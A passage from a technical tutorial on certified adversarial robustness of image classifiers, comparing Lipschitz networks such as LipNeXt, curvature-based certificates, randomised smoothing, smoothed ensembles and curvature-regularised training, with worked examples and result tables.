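| Gradient | 0.2305 | β or γ | one run and one gradient per rival |
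| Lipschitz, anchored | 0.2369 | K anchored at the input | one run and a new K |
| Gradient with K | 0.2375 | β or γ, and K | one run and one gradient per rival |
| Optimisation | 0.2425 | γ | many gradients per rival |

The ranking is specific to this network and input. The optimisation certificate is never smaller than the gradient certificate for the same γ, but it can be smaller than m/K if γ is loose enough. It also only covers ℓ2, while the closed-form certificates work for every ℓp norm. The closed form, which Entesari and colleagues present as an advantage over Singla and Feizi's iterative solver, takes less computation but usually gives a smaller radius.

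Each of these radii is a proven lower bound, so for any one rival we can compute several and keep the largest. It makes sense to try m/K first to avoid computing gradients, as described earlier, and to run the optimisation only for rivals that the gradient certificate doesn't clear at the target radius.

### What Lipschitz networks now certify

The example network has a small K by luck. Researchers who rely on m/K usually build networks from layers with a Lipschitz constant of 1. One way is to make the weight matrices orthogonal, so they rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. *Lipschitz Thinking* sorts the designs by how they enforce the constraint. Some add a penalty to the training loss, which makes the matrices only approximately orthogonal. Others compute each weight matrix from unconstrained parameters with a formula that always gives an orthogonal matrix. A third group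 changes the optimiser so that every training step moves from one orthogonal matrix to another.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses the third approach to train networks with up to 2 billion parameters, whereas most earlier systems had at most 32 million. It replaces convolutions with shifts of the image features, which also preserve length. The table gives the networks' certified accuracy, which is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and certifies at the stated ℓ2 radius. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, and Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

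| Data set | Parameters | Generated training images | Accuracy without perturbation | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 512 million | yes | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 256 million | no | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% |

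These radii are small. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a perturbation of length 36/255 spread evenly over all of them changes each by about 0.65 on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

On the full ImageNet, the 2-billion-parameter network reached 41.2% certified accuracy at radius 36/255. A second network of the same size, trained for larger perturbations, reached 22.4% at radius 1. Without perturbation, the first network was 57.0% accurate and the second 41.0%, so training for the larger radius lowered ordinary accuracy by 16 percentage points. Hu and colleagues report a gain of 8 points over earlier work at radius 1, but the earlier network had only 51 million parameters. At 36/255, an 86-million-parameter design called BRONet had already reached 40.7% using generated images, half a point less than the 2-billion-parameter network.

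A larger network can also do worse at some radii. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, quadrupling LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters raised certified accuracy at 36/255 from 71.2% to 73.2%, but lowered it at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting on a small data set, and adding generated images removed the problem. All these percentages assume that the trained matrices are exactly orthogonal, but LipNeXt only approximates orthogonality during training, with a correction at the end of each epoch.

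Curvature-based certificates haven't had a comparable test. Singla and Feizi test mainly on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with some results on CIFAR-10, and Entesari and colleagues use MNIST and CIFAR-10. Neither the *Lipschitz Thinking* tutorial nor Luo and colleagues' review reports a curvature-based certificate on ImageNet or on a network of LipNeXt's size. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255, Entesari and colleagues certified 47.16% of images, against 73.2% for LipNeXt trained without generated images. The gap is weak evidence about the certificates because the networks are so different. Entesari and colleagues' has six fully connected layers, while LipNeXt has 256 million parameters and an architecture designed for images.

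Adding a gradient certificate to LipNeXt would not work because its activation takes the absolute value of some coordinates, which has a kink at zero, so the network has no finite β. A smooth activation would remove that obstacle, but LipNeXt's layers are also designed to preserve the gradient's length. The more closely a network achieves this, the closer g is to K at every input, and the smaller β must be for the gradient certificate to improve on m/K. *Lipschitz Thinking* notes that in the ideal case, where the margin is smooth and its gradient norm is K all the way to the boundary, the score measures the distance to the boundary directly, and m/K is already the exact radius.

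## Classifiers smoothed by noise, and ensembles

ReLU networks have no finite smoothness constant, and for deep smooth networks the provable constant is often too large to be useful. Randomised smoothing avoids both problems by certifying a different classifier. It takes any base classifier, adds Gaussian noise to the input many times, and averages the outputs. The average is smooth even if the base classifier is not, and its smoothness constant depends only on the size of the noise.

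### How noise makes a classifier smooth

Let f(x) be the base classifier's output for one class, on a scale from 0 to 1. It can be a probability, or a vote that is 1 when the base classifier predicts the class and 0 otherwise. The smoothed score is

p(x) = E f(x + ε),

where ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. In one dimension, if f jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0, then p(x) = Φ(x/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The jump has become a smooth ramp.

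When the input moves, the centre of the noise moves with it. The function f stays where it is, and only the Gaussian weights in the average change. We can therefore differentiate the weights instead of f. Along a unit direction u, let z = u·ε/σ, which is a standard normal variable. Then

slope of p = E[f(x + ε) z]/σ,

second derivative of p = E[f(x + ε)(z² − 1)]/σ².

Since f lies between 0 and 1, the second derivative is largest when f is 1 wherever z² > 1 and 0 elsewhere. The expectation is then 2φ(1) = 0.484, where φ is the standard normal density. Swapping the 0s and 1s gives the lowest value, −0.484. So

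β = 0.484/σ²

is a valid smoothness constant for p in the Euclidean norm, and no smaller one works for every f. The argument needs bounded outputs, so it applies to probabilities and votes but not to raw logits.

Yang and colleagues prove the looser constant 2/σ². Their proof bounds |z² − 1| by z² + 1, which averages 2, and so ignores the cancellation between the two terms. They also use the one-dimensional jump to show that no constant below 0.242/σ² works in general. A classifier that predicts the class only in a slab of half-width σ around the input reaches 0.484/σ².

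For a margin between two smoothed scores, the constant doubles to 0.968/σ². With two classes, the margin is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. Halving this margin leaves the radius unchanged, so we can use m = p − 0.5 with β = 0.484/σ².

### The standard radius

Most work on randomised smoothing doesn't use this smoothness constant. For a two-class smoothed classifier that gives its predicted class probability p, the standard certified radius is

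σΦ⁻¹(p).

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter first proved the robustness guarantee for classifiers smoothed by noise, using a lemma from statistical testing. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) derives it from a Lipschitz constant instead.

They first ask how steep p can be at a point where its value is known. The slope is E[f(x + ε) z]/σ, and the average of f has to equal p. To make the slope as large as possible, f should be 1 where z is highest, which means on the half-space z ≥ −Φ⁻¹(p). Any other f with the same average puts some of its weight on lower values of z, and moving that weight to higher values would increase the slope. The gradient norm of p is therefore at most

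φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ.

This limit is highest at p = 0.5 and falls towards zero as p approaches 1. A single Lipschitz constant for p has to cover the steepest case, so it is looser than necessary at confident inputs. Salman and colleagues avoid this by applying Φ⁻¹ to the score. By the chain rule, the gradient of Φ⁻¹(p) is the gradient of p divided by φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), so its norm is at most 1/σ everywhere. The transformed score is zero at the decision boundary, where p = 0.5, so the ordinary Lipschitz certificate m/K, with m = Φ⁻¹(p) and K = 1/σ, is σΦ⁻¹(p).

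Rescaling all the scores by a constant never changes a certificate, but applying a nonlinear increasing function to them can, and here the effect is large. With the untransformed score, m is at most 0.5 and the smallest valid K is 0.399/σ, so m/K never exceeds 1.25σ, whereas the standard radius has no upper limit.

With more than two classes, the radius is σ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))/2, where p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the top class and the runner-up. Only the runner-up needs checking against the top class, as with other certificates based on one shared Lipschitz constant. Researchers usually estimate only p_A and use σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which is safe because p_B is at most 1 − p_A.

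The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier. Smoothing the example network's votes with σ = 0.25 gives p = 0.8346 at the point (0.25, 0), by numerical integration, and a standard radius of 0.2431. The original network's true robust radius is only 0.2425, so the certificate would be false for that network. It is correct for the smoothed classifier, whose robust radius is between 0.2431 and 0.25. The radius can't exceed 0.25 because the origin is that far away and, by symmetry, the smoothed classifier is exactly undecided there.

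### What the gradient adds

For p = 0.9 and σ = 0.25, the standard radius is 0.25 × 1.2816 = 0.320. For the generic gradient certificate, m = 0.4 and β = 0.484/0.0625 = 7.74, and the gradient norm can be anything from 0 to 0.1755/0.25 = 0.702. The certified radius is √(0.8/7.74) = 0.321 at zero gradient, almost the same as the standard radius, and falls to 0.243 at the largest possible gradient.

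The generic certificate requires an extra measurement, the gradient, and usually gives a smaller radius than the standard certificate. It is the best possible from m, g and β alone, but a smoothed score satisfies other constraints besides the curvature limit, such as staying between 0 and 1 and having a limited slope at every value of p. Adding the Lipschitz constant 0.399/σ through the combined formula raises the radius at zero gradient to 0.354, which suggests that using the value and gradient together can give a larger radius than the standard one.

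Two groups found the best certificate of this kind at about the same time: Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing*, and Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020), in *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing*. Both look for the base classifier that brings the boundary closest, given p and the gradient norm g. With p alone, the worst case is a half-space. With g as well, it is a slab between two parallel planes perpendicular to the gradient. Measure z against the gradient in units of σ, and let the slab run from w₂ to w₁. Its edges must satisfy

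Φ(w₁) − Φ(w₂) = p and φ(w₁) − φ(w₂) = σg.

The certified radius r is the distance at which the smoothed score falls to one half:

Φ(w₁ − r/σ) − Φ(w₂ − r/σ) = 0.5.

All three equations are easy to solve numerically. If g has its largest possible value, w₂ goes to minus infinity, the slab becomes a half-space, and the radius is the standard one. If g is zero, the slab is centred on the input. The rival's 10% of the noise then splits into two regions of 5% on opposite sides of the slab, so moving towards one region means moving away from the other.

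| Gradient norm at p = 0.9, σ = 0.25 | Generic gradient certificate | Standard radius | Value and gradient jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.321 | 0.320 | 0.411 |
| 0.351 (half the maximum) | 0.279 | 0.320 | 0.357 |
| 0.702 (the maximum) | 0.243 | 0.320 | 0.320 |

Even a perfectly flat score therefore extends the radius by only 28%. The relative gain is larger for uncertain predictions and smaller for confident ones, as the zero-gradient case shows:

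| p (σ = 0.25, zero gradient) | Generic gradient certificate | Standard radius | Value and gradient jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.161 | 0.063 | 0.170 |
| 0.9 | 0.321 | 0.320 | 0.411 |
| 0.99 | 0.356 | 0.582 | 0.644 |

Levine and colleagues prove that for every possible pair of p and g, some base classifier attains the joint bound exactly, so no proof that uses only these two numbers can give a better bound. They present this as a fundamental negative result. Two of the rival's regions can balance each other and make the gradient zero without surrounding the input evenly, so the nearest one can still be close. On a two-dimensional toy data set of interlocking spirals, the gains were marginal except near the middle of a class that had the other class on several sides.

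### Where the gradient helps more

Mohapatra and colleagues found the same small gain for ℓ2 perturbations but larger gains for other kinds of perturbation. An ℓ2 radius depends only on the worst direction, which is directly opposite the gradient. The certified region extends at least as far in every other direction, and often much further.

When the gradient is as large as possible, the base classifier must be a half-space with a known boundary. Knowing the gradient doesn't improve the ℓ2 radius, but it shows that every perturbation that stays on the near side of the boundary is safe. If the gradient is spread evenly over the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image, changing a single value by t moves the input at most t/√3072 towards the boundary, so the ℓ1 radius is about 55 times the ℓ2 radius. Without the gradient, the certified ℓ1 radius is no larger than the ℓ2 radius.

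On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the method gave significantly larger ℓ1 radii, and larger ℓ2 radii when the attacker could change only the red channel. The ℓ1 radii were still smaller than those of classifiers smoothed with uniform noise, but those classifiers do poorly against ℓ2 perturbations. The new certificate's advantage is that it gives a single classifier useful guarantees against several kinds of perturbation.

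### What sampling costs

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network. The usual procedure runs the base classifier on many noisy copies of the input, counts the votes, and computes a lower confidence limit for p. Salman and colleagues use 100,000 copies and accept a failure probability of 0.001. For any given input, the procedure therefore has up to a 0.1% chance of certifying a radius that is too large. Over the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, that allows for about ten false certificates on average.

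Estimating p from samples reduces the radius only slightly. If 90% of the 100,000 votes go to one class, the lower limit on p is about 0.897, which reduces the radius from 0.320 to 0.316. But sampling also caps the radius at 3.81σ, because the lower limit is 0.99993 even if all 100,000 votes go to one class.

Gradients are much harder to estimate. Averaging the base classifier's gradients over the noise doesn't work for votes, which have no useful derivative. It is also unreliable for a steep classifier. Levine and colleagues give an example in which one component of the gradient is 2N with probability 1/(2N) and zero otherwise. Its mean is 1, but N samples are all zero more than half the time.

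The formula for the slope offers another way, because it needs only outputs:

∇p(x) = E[ε f(x + ε)]/σ².

We can estimate the gradient from the average of the noise vectors, each multiplied by its vote, but every coordinate adds its own sampling error. For a CIFAR-10 image with p = 0.9, σ = 0.25 and 100,000 samples, the error vector has a typical length of about 0.67, nearly as long as the largest possible gradient. Mohapatra and colleagues put the number of samples needed for a useful estimate of the whole vector at 10 billion for CIFAR-10 and close to a trillion for ImageNet.

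The ℓ2 certificate needs only the gradient's length, which takes fewer samples. Both groups estimate its square by taking dot products between independent estimates. The errors are independent, so they cancel on average instead of adding up. Since a larger gradient gives a smaller radius, a valid certificate needs an upper confidence limit on the norm. (Levine and colleagues ask for a lower limit in their text, but their theorem supplies the upper one.)

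The number of samples that Levine and colleagues' estimator needs still grows in proportion to the number of input coordinates, so they tested it on MNIST digits shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels. Even then, significant improvements appeared only with 10 million samples or more, because the error bound is loose. With 100 million samples and an estimate of exactly zero, the upper limit on the gradient norm is still about 0.42 at σ = 0.25, more than half the maximum at p = 0.9. Estimating two quantities also means splitting the permitted failure probability between them, so with too few samples the joint certificate can be smaller than the standard one.

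The number of samples Mohapatra and colleagues' estimator needs grows only with the square root of the number of coordinates. They used 200,000 samples per image on CIFAR-10 and 1.25 million on ImageNet. For ℓ∞ perturbations, the certificate needs the gradient's ℓ1 norm, and the number of samples needed to estimate it still grows in proportion to the number of coordinates. With 4 million samples, they got a small improvement on CIFAR-10.

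Levine and colleagues also developed Gaussian dipole smoothing, which does not use the gradient. It runs the base classifier on both x + ε and x − ε for each noise vector ε. If it misclassifies both, the errors lie on opposite sides of x, and no single perturbation can move towards both. The share of such pairs therefore gives the same kind of information as a small gradient, and it is no harder to estimate in high dimensions. The method improved certificates modestly on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, especially with a million samples, and mostly for images whose radii were already small. It sometimes reduced radii that were already large, typically by less than 1%.

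### Combining several classifiers

An ensemble combines the outputs of several base models. In a weighted ensemble, each class score is a weighted average of the models' scores, so each margin is a weighted average of their margins. Let the weights wₖ sum to 1, and let mₖ be model k's margin over one rival at the input. Yang and colleagues assume that every class score of every model has smoothness constant β. For a Euclidean radius r, their two conditions are:

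- the ensemble is robust if ‖Σ wₖ∇mₖ‖ ≤ (Σ wₖmₖ)/r − βr for every rival;
- if the ensemble is robust, then ‖Σ wₖ∇mₖ‖ ≤ (Σ wₖmₖ)/r + βr for every rival.

These conditions are the single-model conditions applied to the averaged margin. The curvature term is βr because β is the constant for one score. The theorem requires the sufficient condition to hold for every rival, although Yang and colleagues say in their discussion that it is enough for it to hold for the rival where it is easiest to meet.

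What an ensemble changes is the left-hand side. The average of several margins is an ordinary average, but the average of several gradients gets shorter when they point in different directions. For two gradients of equal length at an angle θ, the length of the average is cos(θ/2) times that of either one:

| Angle between the gradients | Length of the average | Linear estimate m/g compared with one model |
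|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | unchanged |
| 60° | 0.866 | 15% larger |
| 90° | 0.707 | 41% larger |
| 120° | 0.5 | doubled |

Curvature reduces the benefit of ensembling. With m = 1, g = 2 and a margin constant of 2, one model has a certified radius of 0.414, and an ensemble of two such models with perpendicular gradients has one of 0.518. The gain is 25%, compared with 41% without curvature.

Averaging the example network with its mirror image, tanh(2x₁) + 0.5 tanh(x₂), shows the effect. At (0.25, 0) both networks have a margin of 0.462 and a gradient norm of 1.650, but their gradients differ by 35° because their x₂ terms have opposite signs. These terms cancel in the average, leaving tanh(2x₁), which has a gradient norm of 1.573 at the same point. The certified radius rises from 0.2305 to 0.238, and the true radius from 0.2425 to 0.25.

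Yang and colleagues also analyse a max-margin ensemble, which uses the prediction of the model with the largest gap between its top two classes. The conditions for this ensemble have a similar form but cover only two models.

### Smoothing an ensemble

The base models are usually ordinary deep networks with no useful β. Smoothing every model's probabilities with noise gives each score β = 2/σ² by Yang and colleagues' bound, and the curvature term in their conditions becomes 2r/σ². With the exact constant, the term would be 0.484r/σ².

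Using these conditions as certificates would require gradients of smoothed scores, with all the sampling described above. Yang and colleagues therefore build the ensemble first, treat it as a single base classifier, smooth its votes, and certify it with the standard radius σΦ⁻¹(p). They use the gradient conditions only to guide training.

The order of smoothing and combining the models matters. One can instead smooth each model separately and then adopt the most confident one. If all the models predict the correct class, the proven certified radius for this method is the average of the largest and smallest individual radii. Two models with radii of 0.5 and 0.1 would get 0.3, less than the better model alone.

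### Training for diverse gradients

Simply averaging three networks helped little. On CIFAR-10 at radius 1.5, certified accuracy rose from 21.9% to 24.2%. Yang and colleagues therefore introduced Diversity Regularized Training, which adds two penalties for every pair of models that both classify a noisy training image correctly:

- the length of the sum of their margin gradients, which is small if the gradients are short or point in opposite directions;
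- the sum of their margins with the sign reversed, which rewards large margins.

Each margin here is between the correct class and that model's own runner-up. The table gives certified accuracy for networks that were already adversarially trained, that is, trained on perturbations chosen to fool the smoothed classifier. Every ensemble has three equally weighted networks, and each entry uses the best of three noise levels, σ = 0.25, 0.5 or 1. Entries at radius 0 give accuracy without perturbation.

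| Data set | Radius | One network | Three networks, averaged | Three networks with diversity training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.0 | 93.0% | 93.4% | 93.4% |
| MNIST | 2.5 | 24.0% | 24.9% | 34.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 54.4% | 57.8% | 60.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.5 | 21.9% | 24.2% | 30.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.0 | 15.7% | 16.0% | 20.3% |
| ImageNet | 0 | 54.6% | 55.2% | 49.8% |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 43.8% | 44.4% | 44.4% |
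| ImageNet | 2.0 | 27.0% | 28.2% | 30.4% |
| ImageNet | 3.0 | 20.4% | 22.0% | 23.2% |

The gains from diversity training are mostly at large radii. They were larger still for networks trained only on noisy images, where certified accuracy on MNIST at radius 2.5 rose from 12.9% for the plain ensemble to 29.0%. On ImageNet, diversity training lowered accuracy on unperturbed images by more than 5 points, and the diversity-trained ensembles certified fewer images at radius 0.5 than the plain ensemble. A single network trained with MACER, another method, certified 57.0% of ImageNet images at that radius, about 10 points more than any diversity-trained ensemble.

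The theorem doesn't explain the gains at large radii. A margin between two probabilities is at most 1, so with the constant 2/σ² the sufficient condition can't hold beyond r = 0.71σ, even at zero gradient. The exact constant extends this limit to 1.44σ. σ is at most 1 in the table, so the condition can't hold for any result at radius 1.5 or above. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions become coarse at large radii and rely on the experiments there. When they removed one penalty at a time on MNIST and CIFAR-10, they found that both helped, and that the gradient penalty mattered more at larger radii. One plausible reason is that the penalties act on noisy images, where larger margins and shorter gradients should make fewer noisy copies change class, which raises p.

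These smoothed ensembles certify considerably more of ImageNet than the Lipschitz networks described earlier. At radius 1, the 2-billion-parameter LipNeXt of 2026 reached 22.4%, about half the 44.4% in the table. On CIFAR-10, LipNeXt reached at best 55.8% at radius 0.42, while the smoothed ensembles reached 60.2% at the larger radius of 0.5. But LipNeXt's guarantee needs no sampling, whereas a smoothed ensemble of three networks needs about 300,000 network runs per image at the usual sample size.

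## Training a classifier so that its certificates are useful

Smoothing with noise avoids a large β by certifying a different classifier. The alternative is to train the network to have a small β, which ordinary training doesn't do. Singla and Feizi trained sigmoid networks on MNIST in the usual way and tried to certify them at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. With one hidden layer, the certificate covered 54.17% of the test images. With two, it covered none, although the network classified 98.37% of the images correctly, and 85.19% under a PGD attack of the same radius.

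The usual training loss is cross-entropy, which for two classes is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ). It falls as the margin m grows, and neither g nor β appears in it. Multiplying the example network's scores by 10 cuts the loss at (0.25, 0) from 0.489 to 0.010, but g and β also grow tenfold, so the certified radius stays at 0.2305. Training can therefore keep lowering the loss without making any input more robust.

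### What each term is worth

A larger margin, a smaller gradient or a smaller β increases the certified radius. How much each one helps depends on how loose the bound on β is. The table shows how much the certified radius of the example network grows when one quantity improves by 1%, first with the exact β and then with a bound a thousand times too large.

| Improvement of 1% | Gain with β = 3.079 | Gain with β = 3,079 |
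|---|---|---|
| Larger margin | 0.85% | 0.52% |
| Smaller gradient | 0.70% | 0.03% |
| Smaller β | 0.15% | 0.48% |

Reducing the gradient helps more than four times as much as reducing β with the exact constant, but does almost nothing with the loose one. Deep networks are usually in the second case after ordinary training, so most of the methods below reduce β first.

### Why shrinking the gradient can fail

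A penalty on g alone is useless, because training can satisfy it by scaling down all the scores, which shrinks the margin equally. Combined with cross-entropy it does better, because the loss also rewards a large margin. Suppose training can only multiply the scores by some factor c. With a penalty of strength λ, the total is

log(1 + e⁻ᶜᵐ) + λcg.

With s = cm, this becomes log(1 + e⁻ˢ) + λ(g/m)s. Its minimum over s depends only on λg/m, so once the scale is optimal, training can reduce the total further only by lowering g/m. A penalty on β likewise favors a lower β/m.

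The penalty can also be too strong. If λβ/m is 0.5 or more, the best factor is c = 0, which makes all the scores equal and the network useless. For the example network, this happens when λ reaches 0.462/(2 × 3.079) = 0.075.

A larger m/g can come with a smaller certified radius. For example, the margin tanh(kx) at x = 1 has a true radius of 1 for every k. Raising k from 2 to 10 increases m/g from 6.8 to about 12 million, because the margin becomes almost flat at the input. But the slope at the boundary rises from 2 to 10, β grows 25-fold, and the certified radius falls from 0.747 to 0.161. A gradient penalty at training points would favour k = 10.

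### Penalising the curvature bound

The most direct remedy is to add λβ to the training loss, where β is the proven bound computed from the weights. Singla and Feizi penalise the bound for the margin between the correct class and the runner-up.

Reducing the bound by gradient descent requires the derivative of each weight matrix's spectral norm. For a matrix W, this derivative is uvᵀ, where v is the unit vector that W stretches most and u is the unit vector in the direction of Wv. The weights change little in one training step, so one power iteration from the previous v is enough to update v.

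Entesari and colleagues penalise one bound for the whole score vector and adjust λ as training proceeds. They set a minimum training accuracy, 60% in their CIFAR-10 experiments, and raise λ while the network is above it. If accuracy drops below 60%, λ falls again. (The printed rule takes a minimum where it must mean a maximum, since it would otherwise hold λ at or below its own floor.)

### Rewarding the certified radius

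A penalty on β ignores how much curvature each input can tolerate. Entesari and colleagues also propose a loss that uses the certified radius r itself:

cross-entropy + λe⁻ʳ,

with the second term applied only to correctly classified images. Without that restriction, training would also make the network's mistakes more robust. The exponential gives the strongest push to inputs with small radii.

Rescaling the scores doesn't change r, so it can improve only the cross-entropy part of this loss. The loss also balances the margin, the gradient and β automatically, in proportions like those in the table above. The closed form makes r differentiable, whereas an iterative certificate would require differentiating through a solver. However, training must compute margin gradients for each image and then differentiate them with respect to the weights. Entesari and colleagues consider this too computationally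 demanding for large problems, and their CIFAR-10 results use the global penalty instead.

### Training on the worst nearby input

Adversarial training replaces each training image with a perturbed version that an attack has found. Singla and Feizi use the solution to their own attack problem, which is to find the lowest margin within a radius ρ. They add the curvature penalty to the loss at that point and call the combination Curvature-based Robust Training (CRT).

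In the example network, the lowest margin within 0.2 of the input is 0.087, where the cross-entropy is 0.651, compared with 0.489 at the input itself. Within 0.3, the lowest margin is −0.118. Because this margin is negative, multiplying the scores by 10 would raise the loss from 0.754 to 1.45, so training has to move the boundary to reduce it.

The attack depends on the penalty to work well. The solution's distance from the original image equals the gradient norm at the solution divided by the multiplier η, which must be at least as large as the curvature bound. If the bound is in the hundreds of thousands, the "worst" input is almost identical to the original image. If the bound is small, the solution can reach the edge of the ball, where it is provably the worst input for the runner-up class.

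### Results on MNIST

Singla and Feizi tested the two ingredients separately on sigmoid networks at radius 0.5. The last column gives accuracy under a PGD attack of the same radius.

| Training | Certified, 1 hidden layer | Certified, 2 hidden layers | Certified, 3 hidden layers | Correct under PGD, 3 hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 54.17% | 0% | 0% | 83.27% |
| Curvature penalty only | 83.53% | 88.33% | 89.61% | 91.71% |
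| Adversarial training with PGD | 93.37% | 0% | 0% | 96.26% |
| Curvature-based attack only | 95.04% | 0% | 0% | 83.04% |
| Curvature-based attack and penalty | 95.59% | 94.99% | 93.41% | 94.65% |

Among the deeper networks, only those trained with the penalty have any certified images. The PGD-trained network with three hidden layers resisted the attack best, but the curvature certificate certified none of its images. Training the same architecture with the curvature-based attack alone made it no more resistant than standard training did, as one would expect if the attack's perturbations were tiny.

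The penalty makes the network less curved, but much of its benefit comes from tightening the curvature bound. With three hidden layers and the curvature-based attack, the penalty reduced the average bound from 343,582 to 10.2, a factor of about 34,000. The largest curvature found at test images fell only about 50-fold, from 87 to 1.7.

The main comparison uses a much larger radius, 1.58. Spread evenly over 784 pixels, a change of this size is about 0.056 per pixel, close to the 0.058 that fooled one of Szegedy and colleagues' networks on every training image. The other methods are CROWN-IBP and COAP, which Singla and Feizi class as interval-bound training. Such training bounds the values each unit can take over the whole ball and uses the worst scores those bounds allow. The table gives the better of the two methods' results at each depth.

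| Hidden layers | CRT, no perturbation | CRT, certified at 1.58 | Interval-bound, no perturbation | Interval-bound, certified at 1.58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.68% | 69.79% | 89.49% | 44.96% |
| 2 | 97.43% | 57.78% | 87.77% | 44.74% |
| 3 | 95.60% | 53.19% | 90.17% | 44.66% |

CRT did better on both measures at every depth. At a radius of 0.5, its lead in certified accuracy was only 3 to 4 points. On Fashion-MNIST at a radius of 1.58, the lead shrank from almost 6 points with one hidden layer to 1.5 points with three.

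By default, the curvature certificate covers only the runner-up class, so CRT's certified accuracy against all other classes could be lower than its reported figures. If the competing methods' figures cover all other classes, as is usual for those methods, part of CRT's lead comes from an easier test.

The right penalty strength depends on the target radius. In a network with three hidden layers of softplus units, raising the strength from 0.01 to 0.07 increased certified accuracy at radius 1.58 from 6.25% to 53.19% and lowered ordinary accuracy by 2.2 points. In the sigmoid network of the same depth, the same increase lowered certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 93.41% to 90.67%. The weaker penalty had already made most images certifiable at that radius, so the stronger one mainly reduced the number of correct predictions.

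### Results on CIFAR-10

Entesari and colleagues compare their penalty with CRM, a method that trains for large Lipschitz certificates. They also add the penalty to SLL, a network whose layers all have a Lipschitz constant of 1.

| Network | Training | No perturbation | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six fully connected layers | standard | 61.89% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
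| Six fully connected layers | CRM | 60.63% | 42.73% | 24.75% | 12.6% |
| Six fully connected layers | curvature penalty | 62.1% | 52.09% | 40.8% | 29.17% |
| Six convolutional and two fully connected layers | standard | 79.95% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Six convolutional and two fully connected layers | CRM | 58.57% | 36.25% | 18.36% | 7.37% |
| Six convolutional and two fully connected layers | curvature penalty | 61.15% | 49.53% | 33.36% | 16.95% |
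| 1-Lipschitz | SLL | 57.2% | 45.0% | 35.0% | 26.5% |
| 1-Lipschitz | SLL and curvature penalty | 53.2% | 46.6% | 39.3% | 31.6% |

In the fully connected network, the penalty's lead over CRM grows from 9 points at the smallest radius to nearly 17 at the largest, and ordinary accuracy is no lower than after standard training. In the 1-Lipschitz network, the penalty lowers ordinary accuracy by 4 points. It adds only 1.6 points at a radius of 36/255, but 5.1 at 108/255.

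The convolutional network loses almost 19 points of ordinary accuracy compared with standard training. The 60% accuracy target is a likely cause, because the training rule keeps strengthening the penalty as long as the network's accuracy is above the target. A higher target might have preserved more accuracy but produced smaller certified radii.

Curvature training also changes which certificate is best. In a fully connected network trained with the penalty, β was small enough that the gradient certificate was at least as large as the Lipschitz certificate at every test image.

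The fully connected results are averages over two training runs. They are better than those of the network with 47.16% certified accuracy discussed earlier, which has the same layers but lower ordinary accuracy. LipNeXt reached 73.2% certified accuracy at this radius in 2026, also without generated images, so even the 52.09% score is now mainly of historical interest. The older comparisons are still useful for judging what the penalty adds to a given network.

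### Penalising an estimate of the curvature

A proven bound can be much larger than the actual curvature, so some researchers penalise the curvature measured at the training images instead. Mustafa, Vandermeulen and Kloft (2020), in *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks*, start from a valid certificate. No adversarial example exists closer than

the largest value over R of min(R, m/(g + K_R R/2)),

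where K_R is the largest norm of the margin's Hessian within distance R. If K_R equals β at every distance, the best R satisfies gR + βR²/2 = m, so this is the closed-form certificate again.

Finding K_R means searching the whole ball, which would be too slow during training. Mustafa and colleagues therefore replace it with the Hessian norm at the image, on the assumption that the margin is nearly quadratic nearby. The result is no longer a proof. For example, the earlier one-dimensional margin that is straight up to x = 0.5 and then bends sharply has zero curvature at the input, so the penalty there would be zero.

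For a 784-pixel image, the Hessian has 614,656 entries for each rival, so the method never computes it in full. Instead, it multiplies the Hessian by vectors, and each product takes about as much computation as an ordinary backpropagation pass. Ten gradient steps approximately find the unit vector that the Hessian stretches most. Training penalises the length of the stretched vector together with the margin's gradient norm.

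Mustafa and colleagues tested the networks with two PGD attacks, each with 50 steps and 10 random restarts, and kept the lower accuracy. On MNIST, adversarial training, a gradient-only penalty and their own penalty with an added Hessian term all worked well up to a perturbation size of 4.0. Above 4.0, their penalty beat the gradient-only one. On Fashion-MNIST, their penalty also beat the gradient-only one, but adversarial training did better up to 4.0. They describe the experiments as preliminary.

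*Robustness via Curvature Regularization, and Vice Versa* (2019), by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and others, also penalises an estimate of the curvature at each input. According to Singla and Feizi, networks trained this way resist attacks about as well as adversarially trained ones. We could compute a proven β after training with either method, but neither penalty keeps that bound small. The PGD-trained networks in the MNIST table show that a network can resist attacks well and yet have a bound too loose to certify a single image.

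### When robustness must cost accuracy

Some loss of accuracy may be unavoidable whatever the training method. Bahmani (2025), in *A Fundamental Accuracy—Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification*, proves a general limit. Let the robust error be the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong under some perturbation of size at most ε. Then

ordinary error + robust error ≥ share of inputs whose prediction can change within ε.

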